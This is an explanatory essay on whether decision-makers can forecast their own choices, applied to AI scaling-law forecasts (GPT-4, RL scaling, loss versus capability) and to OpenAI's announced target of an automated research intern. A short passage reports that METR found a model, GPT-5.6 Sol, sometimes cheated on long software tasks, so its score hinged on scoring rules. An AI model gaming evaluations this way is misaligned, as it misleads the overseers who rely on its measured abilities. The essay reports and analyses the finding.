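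Joyce takes from the philosopher David Velleman the idea that people have an unusual freedom in what they believe about their own decisions. Whichever belief the director adopts, she will have evidence for it as soon as she adopts it. As she deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on the large run rises and falls with how attractive the run looks, and when she becomes certain, she has normally made up her mind. Forming beliefs about the weather this way would be wishful thinking, but her belief about her decision helps to bring that decision about. Joyce agrees with Spohn that such probabilities do nothing to justify a choice, but he wants to keep them because he thinks beliefs about one's decisions help cause deliberate action.

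In 2007 he added that a deliberating agent who thinks she is free "need not proportion her beliefs about her own acts to the antecedent evidence". Under this claim, which he calls the evidential autonomy thesis, the director may set aside her probability of six in ten.

The account fits certainty better than it fits a credence of 0.6. If she is certain that she has decided on the large run, her certainty settles the matter, but at 0.6 she has not decided and could still order either run. Her state of mind may be good evidence of which way she is leaning now, but she would have to look at records to find out how often people who lean that far end up ordering the run.

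Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment explains the autonomy thesis at all. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever statement lands face up is true because it landed face up, but that doesn't entitle anyone predicting the toss to ignore evidence that the coin is biased.

They also think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. For Ramsey, the director first forms an intention and then, because of it, believes that she will order the run. For Joyce, the belief is part of the intention. If a "credence" has to fit the evidence she already has, and "deliberation" means only the step at which she makes up her mind, then Joyce agrees with Levi that she forms no such credences in deliberation. If half-formed intentions count as credences, or if deliberation includes everything from the first meeting to the last,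 then Levi's side can agree that she has credences about her own choice while deliberating. This seems right about Joyce, who lets her ignore her record, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Hájek, who thinks that her record still counts.

### From "will I?" to "shall I?"

Liu and Price's own explanation comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks the director whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she tries to remember what she thought. But if they ask whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window, answering a question about her own mind by considering the weather. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because she looks through the question about her belief to what the belief is about.

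Moran holds that choices work in the same way. If someone asks the director "Will you order the large run?" while she is making up her mind, she treats it as the question whether to order it, and answers by considering the reasons for doing so. In an example from Liu and Price, a guest house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and then whether he *expects* to order toast. The second question is strange because the guest has been asked to decide, and if he answers "probably", he has not yet ordered.

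Liu and Price think that transparency is more than a practical inability to decide and predict at the same time. If it were only that, the digital assistant in their example could do the predicting for the person deciding. But the assistant does not share responsibility for the decision. They compare tennis, where the ruling of the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye is final, and a phone that predicts the ruling has not made one. Similarly, the director's staff can predict her decision without their prediction becoming her own view.

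Transparency explains why "60%" is a poor answer to someone who needs the director's decision now, but it matters less when the decision takes months. The director can weigh the arguments in the morning, then read her own record over lunch to judge what she is likely to do. Liu and Price can accept this, since she isn't deliberating at lunch in their sense. But then the thesis rules out a credence only while she is making up her mind, and she could give her colleagues a figure between those times.

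### Credences that vanish without news

Hájek also argues that the crowding-out thesis breaks the ordinary rules for revising beliefs. If the director has to give up her credence of 0.6 when she starts to deliberate in March, she does so without learning anything relevant to it. Hájek adds that a rational person's credence today should match what she expects it to be later. If she knows in January that she will have no credence in March, it seems she cannot have one in January either, yet Levi and Spohn allow it.

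Liu and Price's reply about the detective answers part of this, since she too can know beforehand that she will lack a settled belief for a while. But the detective stopped to think because she had learned something at lunch, whereas the director only had to open a meeting to end up in the same position. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it, so their reply depends on whether Moran's view is right.

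In another of Hájek's cases, someone studies a decision-maker without knowing who it is. Suppose the director reads an anonymous file that fully describes the options, values and habits of the head of a laboratory, and concludes that this person will order a large run with probability 0.6. Then she learns the file is about her. Hájek thinks it would be odd for her credence to vanish at that moment. Liu and Price answer that once she knows, she can settle the question by deciding it, and that while deciding she can no longer treat it as a question about a stranger.

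In Hájek's harder version, there are two files, one about the agent and one about someone else. She is 99.9% sure which one is about her, but she could be wrong. If the thesis forbids her a credence about her own choice, she can be sure of complying only by having no credence about either person's choice, even though the other person's decision has nothing to do with her. A defender can say that she isn't yet deliberating about either file. That protects the thesis, but it lets her keep a credence about her own choice as long as she doesn't recognise it as hers.

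Hájek also considers expert advice. If the director trusts a forecaster completely, she should normally adopt the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose the forecaster tells her, while she is deliberating, that there is a 0.6 chance she will order the large run. Hájek thinks she should then have a credence of 0.6 that she will order it, whereas the thesis implies that she should have no credence about it.

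### Resolutions that are hard to keep

Vavova thinks both sides have focused on choices that are too easy, such as which wine to have with dinner. She borrows a harder case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Believing she will stick to the training goes against her evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova wants to avoid the conclusion that people in this position must be irrational, be insincere, or give up on anything difficult.

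She compares this with a runner who never breaks a resolution but has to win her place by lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the first woman would be wrong to think of her 30% as the second thinks of hers, because keeping up the training is up to her. If she treats it as a matter of luck, she may fail because of it.

Suppose the director has kept three of ten promises to finish all safety tests before a release, and is considering making the same promise about the next model. On Vavova's view, her record should affect how she tries to keep the promise, but it isn't a reason to think the outcome is already beyond her control. A smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail has reason to find support and to avoid starting in a stressful month. The director might likewise reserve staff for the tests or give a colleague the power to delay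 the release.

So Vavova thinks that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. She sketches two forms the director's credence could take. It could be higher than the 0.3 that the evidence supports, because the matter is up to her. Or it could stay at 0.3, but she would hold it less firmly than she would hold the odds of a lottery. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the director's forecast. If she says 0.5 for each of ten promises and still keeps only three, her forecasts are too high, even if they were appropriate as an attitude to her own efforts. An outsider would do better to use 0.3.

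Price has moved some way in the same direction. Hájek reports that in a 2015 talk, Price suggested that a deliberating agent may have option-credences after all, but "muted" ones, which play no part in guiding her choice. Hájek calls this a retreat, since a muted credence is still a credence. He also asks what is left of a muted credence if credences are defined by how they guide action, as Ramsey defined them. One possible answer is that it can still guide her other choices. The director could use her 0.6 to decide how many testers to hire this month, and leave it out when she compares the runs.

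### Forecasts that the decider can see

Outsiders also face a limit when the person whose actions they are predicting sees the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a test subject, likes to rebel. If he sees that the machine gives an act a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if he sees a lower figure, he does it. When the researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after seeing its answer, it can't give an accurate figure, even if it has complete information about him and he follows his rule without any randomness.

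Askell compares this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof uses a program that consults the supposed predictor about itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Askell's conclusion goes further than Levi's and Spohn's, which still allow outsiders to predict the choice. But she doesn't find this very worrying, because the difficulty arises only when the prediction influences the act.

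An outsider can avoid the problem by keeping her forecast of the director's decision private. She may also be able to publish it if the director reacts less sharply than Bob. Suppose the chance of a large run is 0.9 minus half the probability she announces. If she announces 0.8, the chance is 0.5 and her forecast is wrong. If she announces 0.6, the chance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and her forecast is correct even though it influenced the decision. She can find that figure only if she knows how the director responds to forecasts.

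A forecast can affect the director even if she isn't contrary. Joyce says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", but Askell points to exceptions, as do Liu and Price. Someone may enjoy defying predictions, or may want to prove her own earlier prediction right. In the second case, Liu and Price explain, her reason is that she made the prediction, and her present credence is not part of it. A director who has told her staff to expect a large run has this kind of reason to order one.

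### What she can say about next year's model

On all of these views, the director can give her two conditional forecasts of a pass, 0.7 and 0.2. The views differ on whether she can also give the outsider's overall forecast of 0.50.

Levi and Spohn would have her withhold the probability until she has chosen a run, and then give 0.7 or 0.2, depending on the run. Liu and Price would let her report her staff's estimate of 0.50 before she chooses, as long as she attributes it to the staff.

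Joyce would let her give an overall figure of her own, but it would change as she made up her mind. If her credence that she would choose the large run rose from 0.60 to 0.71, 0.81 and 0.87, as in the simple version of Skyrms's model, her forecast of a pass would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64. It would be approaching 0.70 although nobody had learned anything new about the AI model. People who heard only the forecasts might think the research was going well.

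Hájek would let the director say 0.50 on the same grounds as an outsider, and adjust it for anything she knows about her own inclinations. On Price's later view she could also say it, as long as the 0.6 it is based on played no part in her choice of run. Vavova would let her say it when she is only predicting. But if the result also depends on something difficult she has promised to do, such as finishing the safety tests on time, Vavova would want her to treat her poor record as a reason to plan better as well as to lower the figure.

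## GPT-4's performance, predicted before its training was finished

Both sides of the dispute assume the director can forecast what would follow from each run. OpenAI had already started training GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023, when it made a forecast of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the run was too large to tune by trial and error, so the engineers wanted training methods that behave the same way on small models as on a large one. They predicted the large run's results to check that their methods did.

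### The forecast of the final loss

OpenAI began with the *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text or code before the later training stages. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is calculated by doing the same for each word of a long text, taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averaging the results. Raising the probability of every correct word from 0.25 to 0.5 would lower the loss from 1.39 to 0.69.

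OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

Here C is the computing power used in training, and the engineers estimate a, b and c from the results of smaller models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The last term, c, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because even a perfect model couldn't always predict what a programmer will type next. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. The smaller models were trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the large run started, without looking at any partial results, and the predicted final loss was accurate.

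To illustrate such an extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the planned run uses 1 unit of computing power and the laboratory has trained three small models.

| Computing power | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One hundred-millionth | 4.20 | Measured |
| One millionth | 2.60 | Measured |
| One ten-thousandth | 1.80 | Measured |
| One hundredth | 1.40 | Forecast |
| 1 (the planned run) | 1.20 | Forecast |

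The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 1.60 and the second by 0.80. If the reductions keep halving, the next two are 0.40 and 0.20, and the planned run ends at a loss of 1.20. In the formula, a is 0.2, b is about −0.15 and c is 1.

A small measurement error can grow when extrapolated this far. If the third model's loss had been 1.84, the same steps would give 1.31 for the planned run, so a difference of 0.04 in the measurement would become 0.11 in the prediction. OpenAI chose to predict loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures across different amounts of computing power.

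The formula also applies only to "properly-trained" models. If the loss in a large run drifts above its expected path, engineers can look for a fault and fix it. A forecast of the final loss may therefore be accurate partly because engineers can correct the run.

### The forecast of coding ability

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short functions in the programming language Python. The formula was

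−(average of log pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ,

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive numbers that the engineers again fit to smaller models. Suppose the left-hand side is 2.4 for a model with one millionth of the planned computing power and 1.2 for a model with one thousandth. The formula then gives 0.6 for the planned run. Converted back into (geometric) average pass rates, these figures are about 9%, 30% and 55%.

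The largest models in this fit had one thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

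These forecasts covered average performance on problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve, so they don't show that OpenAI could have predicted an ability that the smaller models lacked. OpenAI also noted that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

A task called Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds even when the outcome went against them. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. Someone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still.

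*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a constant to OpenAI's formula for pass rates, to account for the errors that more computing power doesn't remove. The constant falls as the model gets more attempts at each problem, and is practically zero with about 100 attempts. How predictable a test is therefore depends partly on how the testers score it.

### A forecast for each option

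The crowding-out thesis doesn't apply to these forecasts, because they are conditional on a particular run. In effect, OpenAI predicted what the loss would be if it finished a run of this size with these methods. The formula takes the amount of computing power as an input and doesn't include the probability that OpenAI would choose that amount.

A director who hasn't yet chosen between a large run and a small one can use the same curve. If her large run is the planned run in the invented example and her small run uses a hundredth of the computing power, she can forecast a loss of 1.20 for the large run and 1.40 for the small one. Levi and Spohn would accept both forecasts and object only to averaging them into a single expected loss.

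OpenAI made its loss forecast too late to help it decide whether to start the run. But the forecast used only small models, so OpenAI could have made it earlier. In the report, OpenAI said it would register predictions before training large models in future, and hoped other developers would adopt the same goal. It thought that knowing roughly what a model will be able to do could improve decisions about safety and release.

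Outsiders could not have made the same forecast, because OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor the computing power used to train it, and its graphs show computing power only relative to GPT-4's. OpenAI's advantage came from having more information rather than from controlling the training run, so an engineer with the small models' results but no say in the decision could have made the same prediction as the chief executive.

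### From loss to practical tasks

Users care about what a model can do, not its loss. For GPT-4, the two were fairly closely related. OpenAI found that the model's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and that it did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after the later training stages. It is less certain whether loss predicts performance on other tasks.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found a regular relation between loss and performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to judge, or jumped suddenly.

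The results also depended on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code. Details of the test could also change the pattern. On a test of common sense, one research group found that performance rose and fell, while another group, which used a different number of answer choices, found that it followed a clean curve.

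These results come from only two sets of experiments, one of which used small models, with at most a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The paper also says that better techniques may overcome the problem. Still, a laboratory that wants to forecast performance on a task from loss first has to check that the task can be predicted this way.

Some of the irregularity disappears if the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss then corresponds to ability even if the model's size and design change. The director's forecast should therefore be conditional on the training data as well as the size of the run, and she may need a separate curve for each dataset she is considering.

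The forecasting method may also be part of the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over a whole text discards useful information, and that no single simple formula fits every task. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual words. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions of accuracy were on average 44% better than those of a standard formula.

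### Forecasts of reinforcement learning

After pretraining, laboratories now put a great deal of computing power into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. The loss formula doesn't cover this stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, propose a separate one:

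R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

R is the pass rate on problems held back from training, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used for such training). They fitted a curve to the results from the first 50,000 hours, and the results from the second half followed it closely. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and predicted its results up to 45,000 hours.

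Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to double or nearly triple the computing power, whereas OpenAI extended its loss curve at least ten-thousandfold. A curve that is levelling off is also easy to extrapolate. If the pass rate starts at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6, C_mid is 10,000 hours and B is 1, the formula gives 0.53 after 50,000 hours and 0.56 after 100,000. Someone who predicted no change after 50,000 hours would be wrong by only three percentage points.

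The forecasts also hold only for a fixed model, fixed data and a stable training recipe. Some recipes broke down in longer runs. Others had different performance ceilings, and doing the last step of the model's calculations more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Because a recipe that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one, Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing between recipes by estimating each one's curve from the early part of its training. A laboratory that does this forecasts the result of each option and doesn't need a probability for its own choice.

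Other results cast doubt on longer extrapolations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a curve that flattens towards a ceiling with one that rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in computing power. Both closely matched the data they were fitted to, but which one better predicted later results varied between training runs and between tests.

The example above shows how much this can matter. The bending curve gives pass rates of 0.40 at 10,000 hours and 0.56 at 100,000. Between those two points, a steadily rising curve that passes through both stays within about two percentage points of it. But at a million hours, the bending curve gives 0.60 and the steadily rising one gives 0.73.

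### Similar loss, different ability

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has released data showing how much the later stages of training now contribute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, responds to an OpenAI proposal for limits based partly on loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

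*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The scores are from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

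Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. The two companies measure loss on different data, so the Claude losses aren't comparable with those in the table.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore have been almost the same for GPT-4o and o3, whose scores are 22 points apart. It would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

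This brings back some of the difficulty that GPT-4's forecasters avoided. When pretraining accounted for most of a model's exam results, choosing a pretraining run determined most of what forecasters had to predict. Now a director who has ordered that run may still have to decide how much reinforcement learning to add and on which problems. If she has good enough curves, she can make a conditional forecast for each plan, but on Levi's and Spohn's view she can't give a single forecast for the finished model until she has chosen one of the plans.

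### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

All these curves describe methods that already exist. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wrote that methods have improved faster than computing power has grown, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing power than outsiders had assumed. If so, a forecast of models several years ahead depends heavily on methods that nobody has invented yet.

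The philosopher Karl Popper described the general problem in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book directed against theories that claim to predict the course of history, such as Marxism. An article in Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

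The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper supports it by arguing that someone who could say today exactly what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. For example, a researcher who predicts a new training method in enough detail for a colleague to try it has already invented the method.

Suppose the director has decided to do a large run in two years' time with the best method then available. She has finished deliberating, so the crowding-out thesis no longer applies. But she still can't draw the curve for that run until somebody finds the method, because she would need to train small models with it. Levi's and Spohn's arguments don't apply to her conditional forecasts, but Popper's does.

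Outside analysts are in the same position, since having no say in the decision doesn't tell them what researchers will find. A laboratory's staff can foresee things that outsiders can't if they have a method the laboratory hasn't published, but only because they have already made that discovery.

Popper's argument is weaker against less detailed predictions. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss, which nobody would know until training ended, because it already knew how to measure loss and had a pattern to extend. The conclusion that history is unpredictable is also too broad, because a discovery may leave some things unchanged. For example, a new training method doesn't change what the old one would have produced.

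Forecasters can also predict that discoveries will come, and roughly how much they will help, without knowing what they are. For example, if better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, an analyst might expect them to do so again. Such a forecast depends on a steady pace, and the pace has changed at least once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer. Anyone inside or outside a laboratory who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress.

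A trend over time is also harder to interpret than the curve OpenAI used for GPT-4, because scores and losses by date reflect both what researchers discovered and how much computing power the laboratories decided to buy. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power, which would help show how much of the change came from larger runs.

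## OpenAI's dated target for an automated research intern

Trends show where models may be heading if laboratories carry on as before. Laboratories also announce *targets*, results they say they are working to reach by a certain date. In October 2025, OpenAI announced two targets for AI systems that would themselves do AI research. Its leaders described the targets partly as predictions and partly as plans, and less than a year later the company said it had met the first.

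### The announcement

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI held a livestream with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki said the company planned, by September 2026, to have AI "research interns" that would use a lot of computing power to speed up its researchers' work. By March 2028, it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher that could complete larger projects on its own. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong.

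As evidence, Pachocki said that models could already do tasks that take people about five hours, and that this length was growing rapidly. If an intern has to handle three eight-hour days of work, task length would have to grow from 5 hours to 24. That is a little over two doublings, or about one every five months until the deadline.

Altman called both dates plausible but said OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". He called this work the "core thrust" of the research programme and at one point described the 2028 date as "our intention, our goal". The next day he wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that OpenAI might "totally fail"; Kellogg (2025) reproduces the post in *automated research*.

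Journalists differed on whether to treat this as a prediction or a goal. A reporter at The Information called it a "very specific prediction", while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* described OpenAI as aiming to build the two systems.

OpenAI then organised much of its research around the second target. In March 2026, Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company called the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern* quotes Pachocki describing an intern as a system to which one can delegate tasks that would take a person a few days.

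### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days.

The most widely reported figure was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code and running it.) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as three days of research output, but OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran. An agent-workday is eight hours, so a researcher who left one agent running day and night would reach 3.0, whether or not it produced anything useful.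 eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly describes the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also reported that, at the prices it charges customers, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August, up from around $150 in early July. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that the median jumped when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they had more computing power.

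The agents' success rate is more relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention, and the definition includes longer tasks that take a few days.

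In November OpenAI published newer measurements. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't set a success rate. One could say that an agent "can carry out" multi-day tasks if it finishes one in three of those it receives, though one could also object that no employer would keep an intern with that success rate.

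### Outside assessments

The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes the company for setting the goal, defining it, measuring its own progress and publishing the assessment.

The nearest independent evidence concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model sometimes cheated, and that METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers the second figure too high for its test to measure reliably.

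If "a few days" means 24 working hours, the model fell well short of the target under one scoring method and far exceeded it under the other. So even an independent judge would have needed rules for borderline cases, preferably written before the test, to settle whether the model met the target. METR's independence was also limited, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

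Altman later said he would give outside safety researchers the same access as employees. The pilot programme OpenAI announced in November was much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Intending and predicting

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed the difference between these two kinds of statement in *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, although the grammar is the same. One way to tell them apart is to ask the speaker why. Someone making a prediction will give evidence, such as a feeling of nausea, while someone expressing an intention will give a reason for acting, such as wanting some air. The same distinction applies to Hieronymi's player, who may either predict a loss or decide on one.

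Pachocki's remark about the growing length of tasks is evidence that an intern was coming. He also said automated researchers could help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. That is a reason to build one, but it makes success by September more likely only if it motivates people to work on it.

Anscombe also asks where the mistake lies when words and facts don't match. She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective records everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the man did. Read as a forecast, OpenAI's statement is like the detective's record, and it would have been false if the company had no automated research intern by the end of September 2026. Read as an intention, it is like the shopping list, and the failure would have been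 in the company's work.

In their 1958 article *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, the philosophers Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that a person can be certain of what she will do without any evidence, because she has decided to do it. Her decision ends her uncertainty, though she has learned nothing new about herself. She can still add "unless something stops me". They thought that if she instead predicted her action from her past behaviour, she would be treating it as outside her control.

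OpenAI's leaders could say that the company would work on automated research because they had decided to make it their main project. They didn't need to study how often the company had kept to such plans. But their decision couldn't make them certain that agents would be able to do several days of research. They needed evidence for that, and Altman gave some when he brought up the goals that OpenAI had missed.

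In a 1971 lecture, *Intention and Uncertainty*, the philosopher Paul Grice doubted that anyone can intend to do something she isn't sure she will do. In his example, a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. His listener can fairly object that he should have said he hoped to go, or that he would go if he could. By this standard, a company that might "totally fail" to build an intern doesn't yet intend to build one. It aims to, so Altman's word "goal" is more accurate than "intention".

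Others think Grice requires too much certainty. Donald Davidson describes a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. The man doubts that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. Anscombe describes a man hanging by his fingers from a cliff who is certain he will have to let go but is still determined not to. Much ambitious research seems closer to making the carbon copies than to going to the concert. But if Davidson is right, the public can learn very little from an announced intention about how likely the speaker thinks success is. A listener who uses "intend" in Grice's way will take the speaker to be nearly certain of success, even if the speaker would have made the same statement with a one-in-three chance.

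A promise, unlike a stated intention, entitles the listener to rely on the speaker. Berislav Marušić, whose example of a marathon runner Vavova borrowed, asks in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013) whether someone may sincerely promise to do something that the evidence suggests she will probably not do. For example, people who marry know how many marriages end in divorce. He rejects the idea that they should promise only to try to stay married, because that would not be much of a vow. He argues that they may promise to stay married, and believe that they will, if keeping the promise is up to them and they have good enough reasons to keep it.

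A laboratory could use this argument only for promises about its own choices. Suppose OpenAI had often taken computing power away from long-term projects when its products needed it. It could still sincerely promise to reserve a tenth of its chips for automated research this time, because that is its own choice. It could not promise in the same way that the research would succeed, since that also depends on whether the methods work. Altman promised neither. He said that OpenAI might fail, which avoided misleading people but also gave them less to hold the company to.

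### Why the result is hard to score

OpenAI's target is harder to check than the forecasts of a weather service, which makes one every day. The target was a single statement with no probability attached, and "by September" would have been just as true if the intern had arrived in April. Unlike a weather forecaster, OpenAI could also affect the outcome.

Suppose a laboratory's director announces a target for next year. She thinks the project has a 50% chance of being on schedule at the halfway point. If it is, it has a 90% chance of succeeding. If it is behind, it has a 50% chance of succeeding if she changes nothing, or an 80% chance if she moves chips to it from other projects.

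| What she does if the project is behind | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| Moves chips from other projects | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 |

The difference of 0.15 comes from effort, not foresight. If she meets the target, outsiders can't tell whether she foresaw how the research would go or rescued it by diverting resources from other work. Levi and Spohn would add that while she is deciding whether to move the chips, she can give a figure for each option but can't combine the two into one. Their thesis doesn't apply to OpenAI's choice to pursue the intern, which it had already made when it announced the target, but it could apply to the smaller choices OpenAI still had to make over the next eleven months.

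The director may also judge whether she has succeeded. Suppose she always moves the chips, and in half the cases where the project falls short, she finds a looser reading of the target under which it counts as a success. She will then announce success with probability 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.925. An outsider who hears the announcement should still be about 0.85 / 0.925 = 92% confident that she met the target as people first understood it.

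The same leniency makes an announcement of success less reliable when the target is harder. If the real chance of success is only 0.2, she will announce success with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and only a third of those announcements will be true in the original sense.

The wife of Anscombe's shopper points out that he bought margarine when butter was on the list. Anscombe remarks that it would be absurd for him to correct the mistake by changing the word on the list. A laboratory that defines its own target can do something close to changing the list without anyone else noticing, and perhaps without realizing it.

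The evidence that OpenAI did so is mixed. In March, almost six months before the company announced success, Pachocki had already mentioned tasks lasting a few days, so OpenAI did not invent that part of the definition to fit the result. But neither his October description of the intern nor the one Hvylya quotes includes "well-defined" or "under human direction". Hvylya had told readers to expect a system that handled small research problems "by itself". The September definition also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs in Altman's post.

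### A target that xAI missed

In July 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI would release its Grok 3 model at the end of that year. In August he was more cautious, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hoped for a release in 2024 if things went well. In early January 2025 Musk announced that pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model on 17 February, about seven weeks late.

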